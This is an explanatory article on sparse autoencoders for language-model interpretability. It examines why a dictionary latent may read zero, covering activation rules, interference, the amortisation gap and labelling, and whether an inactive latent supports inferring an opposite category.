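# What It Means When a Feature in a Sparse Dictionary Does Not Activate

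## How a sparse dictionary describes a network's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds that activity from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a latent, and researchers give latents short descriptions, such as "Arabic script" or "legal terms". At any one point in a text, nearly all latents are exactly zero. The few with positive values make up the SAE's description of what the network represents at that point.

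Suppose a dictionary contains a latent labelled "animals", and it does not activate on the sentence "The vet kept Biscuit in overnight." This zero could arise in four ways. The network may represent nothing to do with animals there. It may have placed Biscuit in a category that rules animals out, such as human patients. It may represent an animal even though the latent failed to fire, perhaps because a narrower latent for pets fired instead. Or the dictionary may have no latent for animals in general, because this one responds to wildlife writing and whoever labelled it chose too broad a word. The zero alone therefore doesn't justify the conclusion "not about animals", since a failed firing or a missing latent is a fact about the dictionary and leaves open what the network represents.

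### Directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token at every layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studied two models, and this vector has 512 entries in the smaller one. Single entries, or neurons, rarely have one clear meaning. In the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

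Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature, or property the network represents, has its own direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that a feature may still depend on the text in a non-linear way. The hypothesis only requires the step from feature values to activation vector to be linear. Some concepts may need a curved surface, or manifold, instead of a single direction.

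A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but text has far more than 512 properties worth tracking. The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had to store five synthetic features in two dimensions. When all the features were often present, the network stored the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. These directions did not represent opposite meanings, since the synthetic features had no meanings. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five in a pentagon.

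When one feature is present, a measurement along another feature's direction also changes a little, which is called interference. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) work out how much interference a network can tolerate. They separate two claims that earlier writing tended to merge. Linear representation is the claim that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility is the further claim that, for each feature, one fixed weighted sum of the neurons recovers the feature's value to within a small error.

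If at most k of m features are present at a time, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for both claims to hold, and provably not much less will do. The number of features can thus grow exponentially with the width of the layer. With an unrestricted decoding method, about k log(m/k) dimensions would suffice, so an activation vector can hold information that no simple linear measurement extracts cleanly. Adding a bias and an activation function to the linear measurement, as in an SAE's encoder, makes little difference. The interference can also be negative, so that the presence of one feature lowers the reading for another.

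### The autoencoder and its loss

If activation vectors are sums of a few directions out of many, an algorithm might recover those directions from a large sample of vectors. This method, called dictionary learning, is older than language models. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, applied it to photographs of natural scenes. They conjectured that any image can be described with "a small number of descriptors out of a large set", and minimised a function with two terms, the squared error of the reconstruction and a penalty for spreading activity over many descriptors. From 16 by 16 pixel patches, their algorithm learned small, oriented, edge-like elements much like the patterns that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to.

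Cunningham and colleagues credit Yun and colleagues with an application to a language model in 2021, but the current wave of work dates from 2023. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small models that September. A month later Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, published their decomposition of a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents and eight billion activation vectors as training data. Their encoder and decoder are

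z = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

The encoder subtracts b_d, a fixed vector that serves as an origin, from the activation vector x and multiplies the result by W_e, which has one row for each latent. This gives each latent a weighted sum of the shifted neuron activations, and adding the latent's entry in b_e gives its pre-activation. ReLU keeps positive pre-activations and replaces negative ones with zero, giving the latent activations z. Each column of W_d is a decoder direction, the vector that an active latent adds to the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to its activation. Later designs such as TopK and JumpReLU replace ReLU with other rules for choosing which latents are active.

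Training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

averaged over the training vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges λ for every unit of activation.

The penalty makes zero the default value for each latent. Suppose latent i is off, its decoder direction dᵢ has length one, and r is the part of x that the other latents leave unexplained. Switching latent i on at a small value a changes the loss by −2a(r·dᵢ) + a² + λa. This lowers the loss only if r·dᵢ is greater than λ/2. If the direction is present in the activation more faintly than that, the loss is lower with the latent off.

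Neither term of the loss depends on what the dictionary's entries mean, so a dictionary could score well with entries that correspond to nothing the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, therefore treats good reconstruction and the recovery of the network's own structure as separate results that need separate tests.

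### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a network has two neurons and its SAE has three latents, for animals, law and weather. The rows of W_e equal the decoder directions, b_d is (1, 1), every entry of b_e is −0.2, and λ is 0.1. The first input contains only two units of the animal direction, so x = (3, 1). The second contains half a unit of animal and two units of law, as a sentence about a dispute over a dog might, so x = (0.3, 2.6).

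| Latent | Decoder direction | Pre-activation for (3, 1) | Activation | Pre-activation for (0.3, 2.6) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | (1, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| law | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.4 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| weather | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.4 | 0 | −1.06 | 0 |

For the pure animal input the description is good. The reconstruction is (2.8, 1), the squared error is 0.04, and the penalty adds 0.18.

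For the dog dispute, the animals latent is zero, although the activation contains the animal direction by construction. The half unit of animal contributes 0.5 to the latent's pre-activation. The two units of law contribute −1.2 through negative interference, because the law direction points partly away from the animal direction, and the bias subtracts another 0.2. A reader who sees only the latent activations would conclude that the sentence concerns law and has no animal in it.

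The true values, 0.5 for animals and 2 for law, would rebuild the vector exactly with a total loss of 0.25, while the encoder's answer has a loss of 0.35. The encoder misses the better answer because it computes only one weighted sum per latent instead of searching for the lowest-loss description of each input. Lamsiyah and colleagues list this gap between a shared encoder and an input-by-input search as a separate source of error. Retraining could change the animals row to (1, 0.75), which removes the effect of law and gives the dog dispute a pre-activation of 0.3, so the latent fires. But weather would then lower the latent's pre-activation twice as much as it did with the old row, and in two dimensions no row that detects animals can be unaffected by both law and weather. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so interference between any two features can be much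 weaker, but there are also far more features to interfere.

### How latents get their labels

Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, a person or a language model reads passages on which it fires and describes what they have in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated this procedure for neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and Cunningham and colleagues applied it to SAEs. GPT-4 wrote a description from passages on which the latent fired. A model then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other text, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and true values. The scores varied a good deal. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed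 by a subject or object" −0.11.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reduced the cost of automatically interpreting latents to about $200 per million. Its explainer model reads 40 short excerpts on which the latent activates, with the activating tokens marked. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the strongest activating examples are still the standard way to characterise a latent.

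A label is therefore mainly a summary of when a latent fires. Some pipelines also use text on which it does not fire. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a labelling prompt with ten documents on which the latent fires and ten on which it does not. Paulo and colleagues use non-firing text to score labels, by having a second model use the label to sort 100 firing excerpts from 100 non-firing ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stricter test that adds excerpts on which the latent does not fire but another latent with a similar decoder direction does.

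These tests mostly check for silence where it is easy to predict. If an "animals" latent fires only on wildlife writing, its label still correctly predicts firing on wildlife passages and silence on nearly all random passages, since most of those mention no animals. The label scores well because the test rarely includes the passages about pets and livestock that would show it is too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) shows a similar problem in eight latents whose labels scored above 0.9 but whose sensitivity, the probability that a latent fires when its concept is present, was zero on newly generated text. For three of the eight, the zero may be due to how the generated passages began. In their grading of evidence, Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label as weak if it rests only on selected activating examples, and reserve the top grade for labels that survive hard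 negatives and counterexamples.

Even a well-studied latent can fail to fire on some instances of what it represents. The best-known example from Bricken and colleagues is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, so its firing is strong evidence of this script. Yet in a random sample, the latent did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the". A different Arabic latent fired at exactly those places. Cunningham and colleagues found the same pattern with a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents fire on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't".

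### Latents, features and concepts

A zero for the "animals" latent could be reported as a fact about the latent, the network or the sentence, so each needs its own term. A latent is an entry in the learned dictionary, and a calculation determines whether it fires. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, which a latent may or may not track. A concept is a description, such as "text about animals", that a person gives to a latent or a feature.

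The literature does not use the word "feature" consistently. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, separate latents from features in this way, whereas Bricken and colleagues and Paulo and colleagues call the dictionary entries themselves features. For Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a feature is a numerical value and a concept is a description in natural language. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text that exists independently of any model. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and tentatively favoured defining features as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic about whether networks are really made of features at all.

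A latent can fit its concept and still be a poor guide to what the network is doing. Anthropic describes two latents that anyone would have labelled "green" from their activating examples. Both fire on the word "green" and in related contexts, and they have similar effects on the next word. Both were active on the same token of a question that asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from green to red. Suppressing the other did not change the answer, because that latent contributes to writing hexadecimal colour codes. When the question asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

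## Why a latent reads zero

Whether a latent with a given pre-activation fires depends on the SAE's activation rule. Four rules are in common use, each with a different condition for firing.

### Four rules for silence

ReLU outputs zero when a latent's pre-activation is zero or negative. Suppose the weighted sum, or projection, for an "animals" latent is 0.8 and the latent's bias is −1.0. The pre-activation is −0.2, so the latent reads zero. The projection is still positive, so the activation vector points partly along the latent's encoder direction, but not far enough to overcome the bias.

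The bias has two jobs under ReLU, and they conflict. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. If inputs without the feature produce pre-activations of up to 0.45, ReLU lets the latent fire faintly on them. Lowering the bias by 0.5 stops this, but it also cuts a true reading of 2 down to 1.5. Their alternative, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold θ:

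JumpReLU(π) = π if π is above θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ at 0.5, a pre-activation of 0.45 becomes 0 and a pre-activation of 2 stays at 2.

Training sets each latent's threshold θ by trading reconstruction accuracy against sparsity. The JumpReLU loss adds a fixed penalty λ for every active latent, whatever its value. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive how the average loss changes with θ, and the change is zero where the reconstruction benefit of a latent firing at exactly θ averages λ. Below that point, the average benefit of activating the latent is smaller than the penalty. A higher λ would generally raise θ and silence the latent on more inputs, even with no change in the language model.

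TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so it has no fixed threshold. If k is 2 and three latents have pre-activations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the third reads zero because the other two are larger. On a different input, the same latent could fire at 0.3 if at most one other latent scored higher. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced the rule for small image datasets, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) brought it to language models, with a dictionary of up to 16 million latents for GPT-4.

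With BatchTopK, whether a latent reads zero during training also depends on the other inputs in the batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest activations across a training batch of n activation vectors, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. In one of their SAEs, some activation vectors used a single latent and others more than 80. Take k = 2 again and a batch of two inputs, so four activations are kept. If one input has activations of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and the other has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, all three of the first input's latents fire. If the other input has 1.2, 1.1 and 0.8 instead, only the first input's latent at 0.9 fires.

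That dependence would be awkward in a measuring tool, so BatchTopK SAEs drop it after training. Bussmann and colleagues take the smallest activation kept in each of many batches and use the average as a single threshold for every latent. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the same change. In the two batches above, the smallest activations kept are 0.5 and 0.8, which gives a threshold of 0.65. The latent at 0.6 therefore reads zero on this input, even though it fired on the same input in one of the two training batches.

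The next table lists the possible readings for that third latent. Every row has the same activation vector and the same pre-activation of 0.6.

| Rule | Condition | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | 0.6 |
| JumpReLU | learned threshold of 0.5 | 0.6 |
| JumpReLU | learned threshold of 0.65 | 0 |
| TopK | k = 2 | 0 |
| BatchTopK, in training | weak companion in the batch | 0.6 |
| BatchTopK, in training | strong companion in the batch | 0 |
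| BatchTopK, in use | fixed threshold of 0.65 | 0 |

Real SAEs differ by more than this, because each rule comes with its own training run and therefore its own weights.

Some latents read zero on every input. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents in their experiments died, and they cite an Anthropic dictionary of 34 million latents in which only 12 million were alive. Two changes to the training procedure cut the share to 7% in their largest dictionary. A dead latent's zero carries no information about the input, so a latent's overall firing rate is worth checking before anyone interprets its zeros.

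### What a zero passes on and what it discards

A latent at zero adds nothing along its decoder direction, and the decoder receives no other information about it. The reconstruction can still have any component along that direction, because the fixed vector b_d and the active latents also contribute to it.

The dog dispute from the previous section shows this. The animals latent, with decoder direction (1, 0), was inactive, and the law latent fired at 1.5. The reconstruction is (1, 1) + 1.5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.1, 2.2). Along the animals direction, b_d contributes 1 and the law latent subtracts 0.9, leaving 0.1. If b_d is close to the average activation vector, an inactive latent means roughly "no addition to the usual amount", which may be well above zero for a common feature.

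The zero also discards the pre-activation. Under a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, values of 0.45, 0 and −6 all become zero. At 0.45, slightly different wording might have activated the latent, while at −6 it was far from firing. Researchers therefore distinguish near-zero from negative pre-activations. The encoder already computes these values, so recovering them takes almost no extra work. Gao and colleagues tested whether their dictionaries had picked up 61 known properties of text, such as its language or sentiment, by fitting classifiers to pre-activations, which preserve these differences.

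Finding out why a pre-activation is negative requires looking at the terms that sum to it. In the ReLU example above, the projection was positive, and the bias alone brought the sum down to −0.2. In the dog dispute, the value of −0.9 came mostly from interference from the law feature.

### When a search would have used the latent

In the dog dispute, the encoder also failed to produce a better sparse code for the same vector, one in which the animals latent was on. The difference between the encoder's one-pass output and the best sparse code is called the amortisation gap.

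O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the amortisation gap cannot be zero in the setting SAEs are built for. In that setting, the network compresses N features into M < N dimensions, and any K of the features can be present together, where K ≥ 2. The compression is mild enough that a search could recover every feature value up to its sign, but the SAE's encoder, a linear map followed by ReLU, cannot.

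The proof depends on what happens when two features occur together. Suppose feature 1 alone, with value 1, gives latent 2 a pre-activation of −0.3, which ReLU correctly turns into zero. When both features are present with value 1, their contributions add because the encoder is linear up to the ReLU, so latent 2 receives 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 instead of the correct 1. A positive contribution from feature 1 would also be wrong, because latent 2 would then fire when feature 1 is present alone. Feature 1 must therefore have no effect on latent 2, and the same holds for every other pair. This requires N independent readings, but a vector with M entries can supply only M.

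A latent that reads 0.7 instead of 1 has the wrong size but still fires. When the feature is weak, the same error can stop the latent from firing. With feature 2 at 0.2, latent 2 receives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and reads zero even though the feature is present. The theorem guarantees some error somewhere, but it doesn't establish how often the error takes this form. It is also a worst-case result. In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues reconcile it with earlier proofs that a well-initialised encoder finds the right latents with high probability when the features come from a suitable random distribution.

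In their experiments with 16 synthetic features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them present at a time, they scored each encoder by the average correlation between the true feature values and its output. An encoder with an extra hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the standard one when both were trained on the true values. The advantage grew slightly with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. On activations from GPT-2 Small, the standard SAE used 35.7 latents per token on average, while the SAE with the extra hidden layer used 31.1 and had a lower reconstruction error. They also ran an iterative search, which never produced an exact zero, so they counted values below 0.00001 as off. Exact zeros therefore come from the activation rule, and other ways of computing a sparse code need not produce them.

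The appendix of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) presents an argument for leaving the gap alone, which is that a network could hardly use features that only an iterative search can recover from its activations. On this view, a simple encoder guards against finding structure that the network itself cannot use. The paper leaves the question open. O'Neill and colleagues think the restriction is too strict, because the activations they study result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation.

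Both sides have a point, because a layer of the network applies weighted sums and simple non-linearities to its input, much as an SAE encoder does, but several layers in a row can compute more. The gap shows that a latent can read zero even when the best code in the same dictionary would include it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) makes the same point about standard SAEs. Finding out whether the network would have used the missing feature takes an experiment on the network.

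### Concepts that a rule cannot isolate

A better encoder would not help if no latent of the permitted kind could single out the concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines this using a latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which it fires. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the receptive field is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others.

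A latent with a single cut-off along one direction can't isolate a middle level of intensity. Suppose mild, moderate and severe versions of something lie along that direction at 1, 2 and 3. A latent that fires above 2.5 isolates the severe version, but one that fires above 1.5 to include the moderate version also fires on the severe one.

TopK fails differently because its receptive fields depend on how each latent compares with the others, so they are shaped like wedges fanning out from a point. The encoder in Gao and colleagues' version has no bias apart from subtracting the origin, so tripling the shifted vector triples every pre-activation and leaves the ranking unchanged. TopK therefore selects the same latents for the mild and the severe version, with different values. It also gives every input the same number of latents, although some concepts need more dimensions than others.

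Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on synthetic clusters, each standing for one concept. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 for a perfect match. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster nearer the origin, which no flat boundary could isolate. In a second experiment, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded that cluster's dimension.

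Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE to avoid both problems. Under its rule, called SpaDE, each latent responds to the distance between the activation vector and a learned prototype, and the number of active latents can vary. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. SpaDE makes an assumption too, that distance separates concepts. They present it as an example of fitting the rule to the data and don't claim it is best everywhere. Their tests used only mutually exclusive concepts.

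*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), their post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, states that if a concept lies outside the bounds set by the rule, "the latent unit will never activate for it". The cluster experiment supports a weaker claim. The ReLU latents fired on the difficult cluster, but also on its neighbours. The dictionary therefore has no latent specific to that concept, and a reader who looks for one will find either nothing or a latent with a broader meaning. If another latent with a similar label reads zero, that is little evidence of whether the concept is present.

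### Latents that disappear when an adjective is added

Bolik and colleagues tested how stable zero readings are on ordinary text by making small changes of wording. They took sentences such as "This is a shovel." and added up to five compatible adjectives, such as a colour, a size or a condition, for 200 noun sequences in all. If latents behaved like a list of properties, the ones active on "shovel" should stay active when "yellow" comes before it, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and some new ones should also become active.

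Under ideal conditions, it is reasonable to expect that the latents active for two features together will be the ones active for either feature alone. Bolik and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding known feature directions. When the dictionary was large enough, the latents active for a pair of features closely matched this expected set.

On real text, the match did not hold. Adding adjectives to a noun typically turned off between 20% and 60% of the latents that had been active at the noun itself. This share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the network, and the first adjective usually had the largest effect. The pattern appeared in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, as well as in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B.

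The count includes every latent active at the noun, whatever it tracks. A latent that responds to a noun directly after "a" should stop firing at "a yellow shovel". The percentages are therefore an upper limit on how much of the description of the shovel itself disappears.

Bolik and colleagues examined the pre-activations of lost latents to see whether they were near zero or negative. For JumpReLU SAEs, they counted a value as near zero if it lay between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's own threshold, and as negative if it lay below −θ. For other SAEs, they set θ to 0.1, which they call a pragmatic choice. They also ran a given layer's SAE on the activations of all earlier layers to check whether a lost latent had been active earlier in the computation.

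In the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually on the noun. The share was lower in the first layers and in later ones. About 80% of the previously active latents were near zero on the noun at the point of loss and few were negative, so most had faded below the threshold. The lost latents that had never been active earlier were less uniform, and few stayed near zero, or stayed negative, at every layer and position the researchers checked.

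Llama resembled Gemma, but in Mistral-7B nearly all of the previously active lost latents were negative, and in GPT-2 Small few were either negative or near zero. The activation rules may explain part of this difference. The Mistral SAEs use ReLU, under which a silent latent never has a positive pre-activation, so none can fall in the upper half of the near-zero band. The GPT-2 SAEs use TopK, under which a latent with a pre-activation of 0.6, too high to count as near zero, is still silent if enough others rank above it. Bolik and colleagues note that a TopK SAE cannot satisfy the property-list expectation, because each latent that joins the active set forces another one out. The finding that lost latents are mostly near zero is best supported for the Gemma models, whose SAEs use JumpReLU.

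After checking earlier layers, Bolik and colleagues suggested that many lost latents "remain in use by the model" and that the SAE misses them because it reads only a single, later layer. The check does not establish that the model still uses them. An SAE trained on one layer may misread another, and the model could have finished using a direction that was strong at layer 5, or discarded it, by layer 9. The check does show that a latent's inactivity at one layer is weak evidence about the computation as a whole.

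They consider two explanations for the losses and find neither sufficient. One is interference, which they tested by adding random combinations of decoder directions to the noun's activation vector and counting how many latents went silent. In the Gemma models, combinations with only positive weights caused losses of a realistic size, but mainly in early and middle layers, whereas the losses from adjectives tended to grow with depth. In the other three models, random combinations of every kind caused heavy losses, although adjectives silenced about as many latents in those models as in Gemma. Interference therefore probably contributes to the losses without explaining their pattern.

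The other candidate is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. The Gemma dictionaries were trained with the Matryoshka method, which reduces absorption, so Bolik and colleagues argue that they should have lost noticeably fewer latents than the others if absorption were the cause, but they did not. The comparison is loose because all of the Gemma dictionaries used Matryoshka and none of the other models' dictionaries did, so differences between models could hide the effect of the training method. Automatically generated labels also fitted the lost latents slightly less well than the surviving ones, which Bolik and colleagues treat as weak evidence that the lost latents do something harder to put into words.

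Bolik and colleagues separately tested whether the word for a typical member of a category shares more active latents with the word for the category. People rate a robin, for example, as a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers measured overlap as the number of latents active for both words divided by the number active for either, and compared it with human typicality ratings that Shani and colleagues had assembled from classic psychology experiments. The correlation was close to zero for most categories.

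The sets of active latents were somewhat better at sorting words into categories than at predicting typicality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with the human grouping, the best layer of the smallest Gemma model scored between 0.38 and 0.46, depending on the dictionary, and the raw activation vectors scored 0.47. The raw vectors also predicted typicality poorly, so the dictionary is not the only cause of that failure. Overlap between active sets mostly followed the similarity between the raw vectors. If "penguin" leaves more of the latents for "bird" inactive than "robin" does, that doesn't reliably show that people consider a robin the more typical bird.

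## Whether "not active" implies an opposite category

Even when a latent is zero because its concept is absent, saying what is present instead requires a further inference. An inactive "plural" latent seems to imply a singular noun, and an inactive "female" latent seems to imply a man, but an inactive "animals" latent implies nothing in particular. Whether the inference is sound depends on the pair of concepts and on the input, and the zero provides no information about either.

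### Contradictories and contraries

Logicians distinguish two kinds of opposite. *The Traditional Square of Opposition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines two statements as contradictory if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false, and as contraries if they cannot both be true but can both be false. "Biscuit is an animal" and "Biscuit is not an animal" are contradictory, so exactly one is true. "The soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are contraries, because both are false if the soup is lukewarm.

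If a "hot" latent is correctly inactive, its inactivity shows only that nothing hot is present. Concluding that something cold is present requires further evidence, because the text might describe something lukewarm or not mention temperature at all. This is easy to miss because people who say they are "not happy" with something usually mean that they are unhappy with it.

### Plus, minus and blank

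Linguists have faced the same problem in describing speech sounds. Nikolai Trubetzkoy classified pairs of sounds by how their members differ. In a privative opposition, one member has a property that the other lacks. The sounds b and p can form such a pair, because the vocal cords vibrate for b and not for p. In a gradual opposition, the members have different degrees of one property, as vowels do when they differ in tongue height. The phonology lecture notes *Week 2* define an equipollent opposition as one that is neither privative nor gradual. An example is p and k, because speakers make p at the lips and k at the back of the mouth.

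Concepts fall into the same classes. "Animal" and "not an animal" form a privative pair, "bird" and "mammal" form an equipollent pair, and "hot" and "cold" form a gradual pair, as two ends of a scale. A zero from a latent fits only the privative pattern, because it indicates only that something is missing.

Since the 1950s, phonologists have usually written features with two values, so that b is [+voice] and p is [−voice]. The minus value can also define a named class. The [−sonorant] sounds, for instance, are called obstruents and include d and z. Some analyses also leave a value blank, which phonologists call underspecification. English m has no voiceless partner, so phonologists can leave its voice value blank and use a general rule to fill in the plus. An ordinary SAE latent is either positive or zero, so it represents both minus and blank as zero.

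Some analyses of language models do treat negative values as meaningful. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes words from a corpus of simple stories by whether they are positive or negative along several concept dimensions. Among words that are positive on the first two dimensions, those positive on the third are past-tense verbs and those negative on it are present-tense verbs.

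Sociologists use similar axes in word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) explains that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a line with femininity at one pole and masculinity at the other. Researchers then measure where occupation names fall on this line. The paper relates this method to structuralism, a theory of language in which "good" gets its meaning from its difference from "evil". The calculation gives every word a position on the gender line, which makes sense for "nurse" but not for "volcano".

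An opposition can also disappear in some positions. In German, *Rat* ("advice") and *Rad* ("wheel") sound the same because speakers pronounce a d at the end of a word as t. The contrast returns in the plurals, *Räte* and *Räder*. Linguists call the member that appears where the contrast is lost, here t, unmarked, and the other member marked. *Phonological Markedness and Distinctive Features* quotes a comparison with black writing on a white page, in which the more common member of a pair is the background and the rarer one stands out.

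The loss of an SAE favours a similar arrangement. Suppose a network encodes number on nouns along one direction, at +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and 30% of nouns are plural. If the penalty is a fixed amount per active latent, a dictionary with separate "singular" and "plural" latents incurs it for one of them at every noun. A dictionary can get a lower penalty by building the singular value into its general "noun" latent and adding a "plural" latent that is active at only 30% of nouns. It then encodes a singular noun with the "noun" latent active and the "plural" latent inactive, so an inactive "plural" latent on a noun does mean that the noun is singular. Training may just as well produce separate latents for singular and plural, so a reader has to check which arrangement a dictionary has.

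### The closed-world assumption

Database designers face a related choice about what a missing entry means. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) introduced the term "closed-world assumption" for the rule that a statement is false if the database does not imply it. Under this rule, if an airline's database has no entry connecting Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry leaves open whether it does.

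Reiter illustrates the difference with four teachers, a to d, and a list of who teaches whom. In the list, teachers a and b teach student B. When queried for the teachers who do not teach B, an open-world system cannot return any names, because the list contains no negative facts. A closed-world system returns c and d.

Reiter left out negative facts because most domains have far more of them than positive facts. An SAE's description is short for the same reason. But Reiter notes that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented", and an SAE's list of active latents is not complete in this way. Peng and colleagues come close to a closed-world reading when they define an interpretable feature as one "whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept". That definition is a reasonable standard for a good latent, but using it to describe existing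 latents assumes that they never miss their concept.

Reiter's later paper *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory* (1981) lists two further assumptions that databases rely on. The first is that the only individuals that exist are those in the database. The counterpart for an SAE is that the dictionary has a latent for every concept the network uses. The second is that different names refer to different individuals. A dictionary violates the counterpart of this assumption when two latents share a concept, as the two "green" latents described earlier do, and one can then be inactive while the other is active.

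The closed-world assumption can also lead to contradictions. If a database contains only the statement "a or b has property P", it implies neither that a has P nor that b has P. The assumption therefore makes both claims false, which contradicts the statement. The same thing can happen when neither the "singular" latent nor the "plural" latent activates on a noun. Someone who infers the opposite category from each inactive latent concludes that the noun is both plural and singular.

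Reiter proved that a consistent database is safe from these contradictions if all its rules are Horn clauses. A Horn clause is a list of alternatives of which at most one is positive. "No noun is both singular and plural" is a Horn clause because it amounts to "not singular, or not plural". "Every count noun is singular or plural" has two positive alternatives, so it isn't one. The closed-world assumption is therefore safe to combine with the rule that two categories exclude each other, but it can clash with the rule that they cover every case, which is needed to infer an opposite category from a feature's inactivity.

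### Four premises

Written out in full, the inference from a silent "plural" latent to a singular noun has four premises:

1. Firing: the latent fires whenever its concept is present.
2. Domain: the question of singular or plural arises for this input.
3. Division: the two categories exclude each other, and together they cover the domain.
4. Encoding: the network encodes the distinction at this layer and this token.

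The firing premise lets us infer "not plural" from the inactive "plural" latent. The domain and division premises then let us infer "singular". This is a conclusion about the text, and we need the encoding premise to conclude that the network represents the noun as singular. The inference requires that the categories cover the domain, which is only half of the division premise. The other half, that the categories exclude each other, matters for the reverse inference, from an active "plural" latent to "not singular".

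The firing premise often fails, for reasons covered in the later sections on feature absorption and evidence. In the table, it is assumed to hold so that the other premises can be tested separately.

| Silent latent | Input | Does the question arise? | Do the categories cover the domain? | Most that the silence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plural" | the noun "dog" | yes | yes, for count nouns | singular |
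| "plural" | the verb "walked" | no | does not apply | nothing about number |
| "female" | "the chemist" in a biography | yes | nearly | not a woman, so probably a man |
| "female" | a text about volcanoes | no | does not apply | no woman mentioned |
| "positive sentiment" | a neutral report | yes | no | not positive |
| "animals" | any text | there is no contrast category | does not apply | no animals |

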